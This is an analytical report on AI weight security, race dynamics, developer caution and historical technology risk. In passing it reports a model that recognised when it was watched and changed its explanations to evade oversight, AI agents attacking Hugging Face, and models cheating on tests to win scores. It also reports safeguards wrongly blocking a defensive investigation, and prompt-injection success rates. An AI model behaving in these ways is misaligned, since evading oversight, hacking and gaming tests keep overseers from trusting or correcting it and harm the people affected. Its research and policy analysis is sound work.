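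The other priority is safety methods that any developer can use, because they can reduce the competitive handicap of being cautious. If a new method cut that handicap from 0.2 to 0.05, the cautious team's chance of beating three careless rivals would double, from 10 to 20 per cent. Careless teams might adopt the method too if it held them back little, but they might also use the extra safety as a reason to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if companies did not speed up. Because they do, it falls only to 66 per cent.

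The forum writer who worries about investors fears that safety research could make matters worse. If researchers keep showing that more precautions are necessary and no law requires them, careful companies will adopt them and fall further behind. The writer therefore wants more money for policy work, preferably without cutting research budgets. The objection applies mainly to research that adds to the precautions a careful company must take. A funder who takes it seriously could favour methods that make existing precautions quicker and cheaper, at least until rules require every company to adopt the new ones.

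Strong defences also slow down the companies that pay for them. A funder with a few security specialists could therefore ask them to write standards and build tools for the whole industry before assigning them to one company.

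## The dispute over whether security is worth buying whoever leads

A funder who can't tell years in advance whether the leading developer will be careful needs a reason to buy security that holds either way. Brundage offers one in *Why Security Comes First*, written shortly before Donald Trump's second term began. He called preventing theft and tampering the highest priority in AI policy, more urgent even than safety. In an interview excerpted by 80,000 Hours, Tantum Collins explained why better security is a rare AI issue that unites everyone. Jordan, a software engineer, questioned that consensus in a post.

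### Why security might come first

Anyone who obtains an AI model can copy it and put it to many uses. "You can't govern a technology if it won't sit in one place," Brundage writes. A regulator who wants a model tested or withdrawn has to know who has it, and after a theft an unknown party has a copy too. This argument for security applies just as much when the leading developer is careless, since that is the developer a regulator most needs to reach. But security only keeps regulation possible. If no one regulates a careless leader, it will carry on as before, with its models better protected from theft.

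Brundage also argues that secure chips, secure data centres and security clearances take longer to arrange than the gap between one generation of models and the next. Safety research, he says, depends less on physical construction, so AI may be able to speed it up, with each reasonably safe model helping to make its successor safer. He would prefer people to work on security and safety at the same time. He hopes the experts who expect security to take years are as wrong as those who expected a Covid vaccine to take years, but admits he has no very solid basis for this hope.

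Other work supports the claim that security takes a long time to build. Ladish and Heim warned that security is hard to add to a finished system, and that an AI developer relies on a huge number of components. The core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code. *AI Security Priorities* points out that even the most advanced protected areas inside processors depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them can expose the weights. It proposes guarding weights with new hardware, which would have to be designed, manufactured and installed.

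Some protection could come sooner. *CloakLM* (2026) proposes disguising how a model's weights are laid out in a chip's memory. It argues that models already in service are the easiest to protect with software because their weights stay the same across millions of requests. It also notes that keeping a model in one place is difficult in practice, because a developer with many customers runs its model on rented chips in shared data centres, often in several countries.

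The argument from time depends partly on who leads. A model can help make its successor safer only if someone has made the model reasonably safe and wants to use it for that purpose. A careless leader that postponed safety work might never do it. Brundage also expects better security to help the United States keep its lead, which he thinks would improve safety, so his case partly depends on who is ahead too.

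### Fewer holders, fewer chances of disaster

When someone steals a dangerous model, the leading developer still has it. So however careless that developer is, a funder deciding whether to pay for security only needs to ask whether it would be worse for someone else to have the model too.

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, described a future in which very many people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe version. She thought this was most likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, if individuals can soon afford far more computing power, and if organisations can't keep software secret for long. Strong security could change the last condition. Bergal thought AGI was much more likely to end in catastrophe if more than a few well-resourced actors could create it.

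The extra holders can cause harm without being malicious. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain by deploying it but still too dangerous for everyone else, because other people would suffer much of the harm. Among other remedies, they propose limiting how many actors can deploy such systems on their own, including by guarding weights against theft by reckless actors.

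Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the leader has a 5 per cent chance of causing one, the theft adds 19 percentage points to the total risk. It adds 16 points if the leader's chance is 20 per cent, and 8 points if it is 60 per cent. In general, the theft adds (1 − *a*)*t*, where *a* is the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe and *t* is the thief's. A worse leader makes security less valuable because the catastrophe may happen anyway, but a mediocre leader reduces its value only slightly.

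The formula treats the two risks as independent, which fits misuse better than loss of control. With misuse, each additional person or government that holds the model might use it to attack someone. But if training has given the model dangerous aims, the leader's copy already has them, so the thief is partly repeating a risk the leader has taken. The thief adds more risk by removing safeguards or by using the model to build something stronger.

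Protecting only the leading company may not limit how many groups have dangerous AI capabilities. If three companies have similar models and a spy has an independent one-in-three chance of stealing each one, the spy gets at least one model about 70 per cent of the time. The argument for limiting the number of holders therefore supports protecting every company near the frontier.

Some people think having more developers would be safer, because more of them would be working on safety and several trustworthy systems might make a dangerous one easier to contain. This argument supports having several legitimate developers, but it is a weaker reason to accept theft, because thieves are unlikely to publish their safety research.

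### Would better security speed up the race?

The calculation above assumes that developers behave the same way whether or not their models are secure. Jordan objects that security makes winning more valuable, so developers would race harder. He thinks that without any security, only a group willing to build AGI as philanthropy would pay to develop it.

He then noticed that his argument seemed to rule out investment that was already happening. He believed that several governments would immediately steal any AGI a company built, which should have wiped out investors' returns. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building AGI.

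Let *V* be the value of winning if nobody steals the model, *s* the chance of theft and *L* the share of the value that a theft would destroy. The expected prize is then *V*(1 − *sL*). Jordan takes both *s* and *L* to be close to 1, which makes the expected prize close to zero. Since investors paid, they must have thought that *s*, *L* or both were lower.

His claim about racing depends heavily on *L*, the share of the prize's value that theft would destroy. If theft would destroy all of it, cutting the chance of theft from 50 to 20 per cent raises the expected prize by 60 per cent, which strongly encourages racing. If theft would destroy only a tenth of it, the same cut raises the expected prize by about 3 per cent.

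*L* may be low because companies earn money by running models for customers, and thieves would have to pay to run them too. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which developers stop increasing their spending on training and instead use a hundred times as much computation when a model answers questions. A thief who wanted to serve customers on the scale of a leading company would then spend far more on running the model than the theft had saved in training costs. *CloakLM* argues instead that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and eliminate the owner's advantage. That seems too strong for models that need a lot of computation per answer. A company that openly sold a stolen model would also risk being caught. If a model's value lies mainly in serving customers, better security adds little to the commercial incentive to race.

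Stolen models also lose value quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model of GPT-4's level falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, would cost about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two. Short product lives would explain why investors weren't put off, but they raise a problem for Jordan's conclusion. A company that expects thieves to copy each model can protect its income by releasing the next one sooner, so better security might let it slow down.

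Jordan was also puzzled that anyone invests in open-source models, which nobody needs to steal. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gives two reasons why firms pay for research they can't keep to themselves. They develop the skill they need to keep up with the field, and they may own something else that becomes more valuable when others use the research. A company that sells computing power, for example, gains when more people have models to run. This kind of investment doesn't depend on keeping others from having the research, so stronger security would have little effect on it.

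Another possibility, which fits Jordan's argument better, is that investors expect developers to have much stronger security by the time they build AGI. In that case the money already depends on security, and some of it might disappear if investors learned that adequate protection wasn't coming. The $40 billion refutes the prediction that nobody would invest, but it can't show how much more investors would have paid for a company that was safe from theft. The risk of theft may still have reduced investment.

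Governments may fit his argument better than investors do. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model for military use takes few customers from its owner. But a government that pays for AI to gain a military advantage could lose most of that advantage if its rival has a copy, so for governments *L* may be close to 1. Even then, securing the weights wouldn't be enough to protect that advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a rival could take away a substantial part of a lead with operations less ambitious than stealing weights.

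Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, expects security to give the United States less reason to hurry, because its effective lead is larger if China can't steal American weights. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites AI 2027, a scenario in which a foreign power obtains an American model's weights and begins a sprint to copy and scale it up. The scenario is imagined, so it shows only that the story is plausible. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that stealing weights or technical secrets was one of the most common events in games about an AI race, yet the actors still had strong incentives to compete. Frequent theft evidently didn't persuade the players that racing was pointless, though people playing a game don't risk their own money.

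Jordan may therefore be right about some of the money that enters a race, especially from governments, but his argument applies much less to how fast developers go once they are in it. It also leaves out misuse, such as a terrorist group doing harm with a stolen model, which doesn't require winning a race. Jordan says he omitted misuse to keep his post short, and he admits that the case for security is "much stronger" for anyone mainly worried about it.

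He suggests that insecurity might reduce misuse, because if theft were obviously easy, companies might expect criminals to misuse a dangerous capability and decide not to create it. Recent experience gives this little support. Anthropic built Mythos even though RAND had judged that nobody could yet keep out the most capable states.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

Security measures against spies can also shut out critics. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that developers typically announce a frontier capability about three to nine months after creating it. He expects the delay to grow as they divide their staff into closed teams. A few dozen people might then have to judge whether the first AGI is trustworthy, while a similarly small group of executives and officials decides which of their warnings to act on. The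 White House would hesitate to consult outsiders because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI that has the wrong aims but that its overseers believe is safe.

He used to oppose openness for much the same reason as Scott Alexander. He now believes that rivals will race almost as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

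But Kokotajlo doesn't want to give the weights away. He wants developers to publish what their best internal models can do and why they believe those models are safe. He also wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have closely monitored access to the models, without terrorists being able to obtain the weights. He accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner. He objects to secrecy about capabilities and decisions, and a company could greatly improve its protection against theft without adding to that secrecy.

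Protecting AI systems from theft can conflict with letting outsiders evaluate them. Outside access gives more openings to spies and to people who copy a model by training on its outputs, and companies have already withheld some promised access from evaluators, partly to protect intellectual property. *Position* (2025), a paper on the outside evaluation of private AI systems, argues that effective evaluation must protect both sides' private information, and acknowledges that developers have reasons to hide their training methods and data as well as their weights. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws a comparison with computer security, where companies also warned that disclosure would discourage innovation. Transparency increased anyway and doesn't appear to have crippled the industry. That is encouraging, but an AI company that reveals a training method may help its competitors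 more than a software company does when it discloses a flaw.

Secrecy about capabilities can also make it harder for careful companies to sustain a slower pace. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which this happens to two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Gan expects publishing capability findings to ease the race, and doing so needn't make the model weights any easier to steal.

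### Concentrated power

Secure weights may leave one company or state with abilities that nobody else can match. Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought examine this danger by asking whether Western governments should merge their AGI projects into one. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it might provoke earlier and more determined attacks. It would also leave fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, so its leaders could more easily build an AI secretly loyal to them. Hadshar and Davidson think the merger would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain.

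This is an objection to merging developers for the sake of security, not to security itself. The paper lists research into better security among the measures worth supporting whether there is one project or several. It also argues that the American government could provide or require strong protection at several companies. To keep the leader from becoming too powerful, it suggests requiring the leader to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one.

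That proposal deliberately adds holders, so it conflicts with the argument for having as few as possible. Which side is right depends partly on whether AI makes attack much easier than defence. A small number of well-guarded developers looks safer if one extra holder could kill millions of people. But if defenders can keep up, the greater danger may be a single developer that nobody can restrain. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from AI with the wrong aims below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people who study it do. They acknowledge that if the risk is higher, it could outweigh their concern about concentrated power.

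Theft would be a poor way to spread power in any case. Soviet spies helped Stalin learn more about the Manhattan Project than Congress knew, but this gave American voters no control over the bomb. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests sharing the benefits with countries outside such a project so that they have less reason to steal the weights or race to build AGI themselves. Sharing would also narrow the gap between winning and losing that worries Jordan.

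### What each side would have to show

Brundage needs evidence that governments will use the control that security preserves. New legal powers to inspect or stop a secure but careless developer would be evidence of this, especially if a government had used them. Those who argue that security limits how many actors hold a dangerous model need to show that a thief couldn't soon get an equivalent model legally. If an open-weight developer releases an equivalent model two months after a theft is prevented, preventing the theft has kept the number of holders down for only two months.

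Jordan's case would be much stronger if he could name a government that held back money because it expected spies to steal the results, then spent it once security improved. Private investment is less likely to provide such an example, since so much of it arrived while theft still seemed easy.

A useful test of the objection to secrecy is whether evaluators can study a well-guarded model thoroughly. If developers can arrange this but refuse, the obstacle is their reluctance, which weaker security wouldn't remove. Critics of concentrated power would have to explain why the likely thief would restrain the leading developer instead of becoming a second power that the public can't control.

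## Who reached dangerous capabilities first, 2019 to 2026

If leading developers are relatively careful, it should show in how they responded when a new model turned out to have dangerous capabilities. Five cases between 2019 and September 2026 stand out, and a sixth was unfolding that December. OpenAI or Anthropic developed the model in all six. In the first five, the company held something back, but what it gave up ranged from almost nothing to most of a new model's potential customers.

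### Text and biology, 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model's weights in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy in August, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

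GPT-2 looks harmless now, but OpenAI held it back before knowing whether it was dangerous. Doing so cost the company little, because it wasn't yet selling its models, so the decision is poor evidence of what OpenAI would do with billions of dollars of revenue at stake.

The next two cases concerned biology, and by then both companies had a lot to sell. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it had never used before, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule this out as it had for earlier models. It added filters to block help with such weapons and protected the model's weights more tightly.

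In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, as "High" risk in biology and chemistry under its own policy. But it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The precautions didn't stop either company from putting its products on sale as soon as it announced them, though filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists. It also isn't clear who reached the capability first. OpenAI had said in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. The dates show when each company decided to act, and a company with a higher threshold would have acted later with the same model.

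### Hacking in 2026

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. The model had found thousands of security flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of developers' safety practices, and it wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave the model to selected companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before anyone else had a similar tool.

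Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the biggest spenders on computing power will usually find new capabilities first and can use the time before others catch up to build defences. With Glasswing, Anthropic did what people hope a careful leader will do. It turned away paying customers and used its head start to make other people's software safer.

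In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The government disagreed with Anthropic's judgment that the model was fit for sale, but the order came under export-control rules, so officials may have worried more about which countries could use Fable 5 than about how well its safeguards worked. The department later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model.

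OpenAI moved from warning to release faster. In August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale for hacking. Roughly, a model at that level can break into many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking ability.

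OpenAI had other reasons to hesitate. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that misaligned outcomes in one of OpenAI's own safety tests fell from 18.8 per cent for Astra's predecessor to 3.4 per cent for Astra. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. In tests of whether it could evade oversight, it began to recognise when researchers were watching and changed its explanations accordingly. OpenAI disclosed the problem and went ahead, even though a developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour has less reason to trust a good score from such a model.

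Mythos came five months before Astra, so Astra was first at hacking only on OpenAI's own scale. Each company defines its own danger levels, so "High", "Critical" and "ASL-3" are not levels on the same scale.

Encryption may be the sixth case. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) reported that America's National Security Agency was urging immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, both companies had joined the government and six other technology companies in calling for a rapid switch to encryption that quantum computers can't break. The facts were still coming out, and he was waiting for them before covering the story in full. If AI models made the disclosed advances, both leading developers reached this capability at about the same time, and their visible response was to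 warn everyone who depended on the old encryption. thezvi thinks surprises like this would be far more frightening if American companies with closed models didn't have a large lead.

The companies behaved better in these cases than their pledges would suggest. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's review panel, said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

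Anthropic loosened its own pledge in February 2026 and withheld Mythos from most customers two months later, so a company can show restraint without a binding promise. But withholding one model is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development, and Anthropic was free to start training the next model immediately. OpenAI did pause some training that summer, after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

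### Whether the most capable developers are the most careful

The *AI Safety Index* grades nine developers on 37 indicators. A panel of seven experts assigned the grades using evidence up to 3 June 2026, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. SaferAI, a non-profit, scored five of the same companies in 2025 on how well they manage risk.

The table measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI, which runs the index, gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, the highest score yet, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 a year earlier. A general score doesn't show who first reached a particular dangerous capability, so the table also lists the cases above. Its entries for two Chinese developers draw on *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of hacking ability by the British government's AI Security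 Institute (AISI).

| Developer | Capability | Safety Index, 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | How it releases models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4 safeguards; Mythos | C+ (2.66) | 35% | Closed; Mythos Preview for selected partners only |
| OpenAI | Top Epoch score; GPT-2, ChatGPT agent, Astra | C (2.28) | 33% | Strongest models closed, with limits on hacking; some open-weight |
| Google DeepMind | None of the six cases | C (2.01) | 20% | Strongest models closed; some open-weight |
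| Meta | None of the six cases | D+ (1.32) | 22% | Closed and open-weight |
| Z.ai | Months behind on hacking | D- (0.88) | – | Open-weight; delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks |
| Alibaba Cloud | None of the six cases | D- (0.87) | – | Closed and open-weight |
| xAI | None of the six cases | F (0.65) | 18% | Strongest models closed |
| DeepSeek | Months behind on hacking | F (0.47) | – | Open-weight |
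| Mistral | None of the six cases | F (0.33) | – | Closed and open-weight |

The two rankings broadly agree. OpenAI and Anthropic account for every case and have the two highest grades from both organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier, put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same top three places.

The rankings agree much less on the details. OpenAI has the top Epoch score but only the second-best safety grade. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the *AI Safety Index* put it well behind. xAI, an American company that keeps its best models closed, fell from fourth to seventh between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index and now ranks below two Chinese companies that publish model weights.

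The strength of the broad agreement as evidence depends on which companies had a real chance of being first. If two developers took the lead for reasons unrelated to caution, the chance that they would also have the two best grades is one in 36 for a field of nine, one in ten if only the five American-owned companies could have led, and one in three if the only real contenders were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training at the frontier costs so much that one in ten seems closer to the truth than one in 36. The agreement is some evidence that leaders are relatively careful, but it could easily be a coincidence.

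The same grades give little support to the idea that leading developers are careful enough. The highest-graded company got a C+. The index also grades existential safety, meaning a company's plans for preventing an AI system from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Anthropic's D+ was the highest grade in that category, and six of the nine companies failed.

### What a follower did with similar abilities

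Security is more valuable when the leading developer is careful and the developers behind it are much less careful. In 2026, SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology tasks. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with uses in both medicine and weapons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

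CAISI, a testing centre within the US standards agency NIST, assessed the same model slightly more favourably, calling its safeguards "mixed". They allowed the model to help develop software attacks, and they apparently blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the safeguards on American models did. GLM-5.2 also appeared harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had tested. But anyone who runs the model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however good they are.

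Refusals can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that those models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. The zero refusals in SaferAI's test therefore partly measure a benefit to defenders, but they also mean that an attacker would have met no resistance.

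About two months later, in August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2, a far weaker model, but over nine months. By contrast, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic make people register before using their most capable hacking models. They can keep requiring registration for as long as the danger lasts, whereas anyone can get a model's weights once a delay like Z.ai's ends.

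Followers may also have looked less cautious than they were because their models lacked the most dangerous abilities. In July 2026, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 hacking tasks. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. Publishing Kimi K3 was less risky for Moonshot than publishing Mythos would have been for Anthropic, so some of the difference in their release policies comes from the difference in their models' abilities.

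If someone stole Mythos and treated it as Z.ai treated GLM-5.2, the result would be much worse than Project Glasswing. SaferAI's test is good evidence that security at the leading companies is valuable, at least for preventing misuse.

### Why the pattern could be misleading

A developer can announce a dangerous capability only if it has looked for one. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available, possibly by people who intend harm. The *AI Safety Index* found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests and no procedure linking a worrying result to a decision about release. Z.ai published no hacking results of its own for GLM-5.2. If a company like these reached a dangerous capability first, it could easily fail to notice, and observers would then credit the next company that ran proper tests. The record would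 therefore overstate how often careful companies come first.

Independent testing partly addresses this worry. AISI has measured models' hacking ability since 2023 without relying on developers' reports, and the most capable models in its tests have always been closed. Open-weight developers can't hide much either, since anyone can download and test the models they publish. Dangerous capabilities could still go unnoticed in a closed model that its developer tests badly and doesn't give to outside evaluators, or in a model that never leaves the company. Biological capabilities are also harder to check than hacking, because an evaluator can see whether a model has broken into a computer but can't run the equivalent test with a biological weapon.

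The grades have a similar weakness, because companies earn credit for explaining themselves. Ten of the 37 indicators in the *AI Safety Index* concern information sharing, and one of those is whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and they are also the five highest-ranked companies. Careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys, or answering may have helped their grades. Z.ai scored only a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer.

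eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a given model performs. The institute itself concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as companies whose leaders' public reassurances didn't match their conduct.

Comparing how models behave gives a similar order at the top, but the order further down is confusing. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, began publishing results from 17 tests of leading models in December 2026. One test measured how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Anthropic's latest models 4.1 per cent,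 compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google's models did best on a different test, which measured whether an attacker could take control of a model by hiding instructions in something it reads. These attacks succeeded about 2 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 models and 94 per cent of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia.

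Those results are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone's policy documents, but they are a poor measure of caution. Customers dislike a model that cheats or follows strangers' instructions, so companies have a strong commercial reason to fix both problems, and richer companies can spend more on fixing them. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is better evidence of caution because the company lost sales as a result.

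Capability and caution could also go together because of who founded the companies. OpenAI's founders set out in 2015 to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and some of its senior staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted more attention to safety. People who took very powerful AI seriously early on had reason both to worry about it and to start building it before others did. If this explanation is right, OpenAI and Anthropic count as little more than one example because they share an origin, and the pattern might fade as companies without that history catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to be first, and their argument would hold even if the biggest spender were careless.

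The restraint may not have been entirely voluntary either. The government suspended Fable 5 after Anthropic had chosen to release it. According to Hashim and colleagues, by December 2026 a Senate bill requiring approval before the release of advanced models would in effect have written the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Under such a practice, the leading developer's release decisions become increasingly weak evidence of its own caution.

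Commercial motives also make the evidence harder to interpret. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that many people sincerely hold their views on AI safety. But he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals, which gives them an interest in rules against open-weight models. When OpenAI's president warned in August that models like GLM-5.3 would help attackers, he was also talking about a competitor. This commercial interest is a good reason to distrust what leaders say about others. It explains their treatment of their own models less well, since a company that wanted only to protect its sales wouldn't have kept Mythos from most of its customers.

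Finally, the leader keeps changing. Anthropic had the most alarming hacking model in April 2026, although AISI recorded a large jump from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month. By September OpenAI had Astra, and in December thezvi named its GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. Each company led for part of the year, though one has a better safety grade than the other. So while there is fair evidence that the two leading companies are more careful than those well behind them, there is hardly any that the leader is more careful than the runner-up.

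This favours funding security at both companies. A funder who had chosen only Anthropic in April would not have been protecting the strongest hacking model in September. xAI is an awkward case because it was graded F, and nothing in the history since 2019 rules out its taking the lead next year.

### Specialised biological models

All of this concerns general-purpose models, but specialised scientific models can take far less computation to train. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training it took about 10²⁰ calculations, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, but make an exception for tools like AlphaFold, which could help someone design a biological weapon. A university laboratory or a small company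 could afford to train such a tool.

A small American drug company with a tiny fraction of OpenAI's resources found a worrying capability in chemistry years before Anthropic or OpenAI raised its safeguards against chemical weapons. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes the experiment. The researchers took software that normally avoided toxic molecules and set it to look for them instead. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be even more poisonous. The researchers made none of them, and making them would have been the hard part.

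Academic groups can be careful by trying to keep a model from gaining a dangerous ability, whereas Anthropic's controls on Mythos restrict who can use an ability the model already has. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory, reported that they had used AI models of DNA to design new viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. The models' developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data so that the models would be bad at designing them.

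Most university laboratories couldn't guard a dangerous model the way Anthropic guards Mythos, and many wouldn't try, because scientists expect to share their models so that others can check and build on them. The Arc Institute published the weights of its main DNA model, so better security at OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't affect who can use it.

A lead in general-purpose AI may not help much with defence here either. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. If the first dangerous biological model comes from a university, how cautiously it was developed will depend on what the researchers left out of the training data and whether they considered misuse before publishing.

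## Whether technologies are most dangerous when new

Who reaches a dangerous capability first matters most if the capability does its worst harm while it is new. A thief can't steal a model until someone has built it. If the greatest danger has passed by then, protecting the model prevents little harm, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how cautious the first developer is. If the danger grows as more people get the technology, preventing theft is worth more, even when the first developer is careless.

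New technologies can be dangerous because their makers haven't yet seen all the ways they can fail, customers may start to rely on a useful machine before it is reliable, and governments need time to write rules for it. "Most dangerous when new" could mean that each use is riskiest early on, that total harm is greatest early on, or that the worst single disaster is most likely at first use. Historical evidence supports the claim about each use fairly well, mostly contradicts the claim about total harm, and is mixed on the worst disaster.

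### Accidents per flight and per reactor

Commercial jets are the clearest case of a technology that was riskiest to use when it was new. In 1959, at the start of the jet age, they had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which used Boeing's figures. Ten years later they had fewer than five. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. That is roughly 1/200 of the 1959 rate, though the two organisations don't count exactly the same accidents.

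Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra measured the risk to passengers, including the risk from deliberate attacks. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their worldwide results:

| Period | Risk of death each time a passenger boards |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
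| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of flying has roughly halved every decade, whereas the rate of fatal accidents fell about sevenfold in the first ten years of the jet age. Engineers learned a great deal from early accidents. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air because repeated pressurisation had weakened their cabins. Once investigators found the cause, every later manufacturer could design against it.

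A new version of an old machine can bring back some of the early danger. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 0.27 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million departures for the 737 MAX, and 0.08 for the previous generation of 737s. The MAX figure comes from only two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, so it is a very rough estimate of the aircraft's risk. But the same new flight-control software contributed to both, on a type of aircraft airlines had flown for half a century. AI developers replace their models every few months, so their customers are nearly always using a recent version.

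The operator's experience matters too. After the United States deregulated its airlines, new companies began flying jets that older airlines already knew well. *Airline Safety* found that between 1979 and 1986, passengers on the new airlines faced on average twelve times the risk of death per flight that passengers on the older ones did. Most of the new airlines had perfect records, so a few of them accounted for the whole difference. A mature technology can therefore still be dangerous in the hands of someone who has just acquired it, such as a thief.

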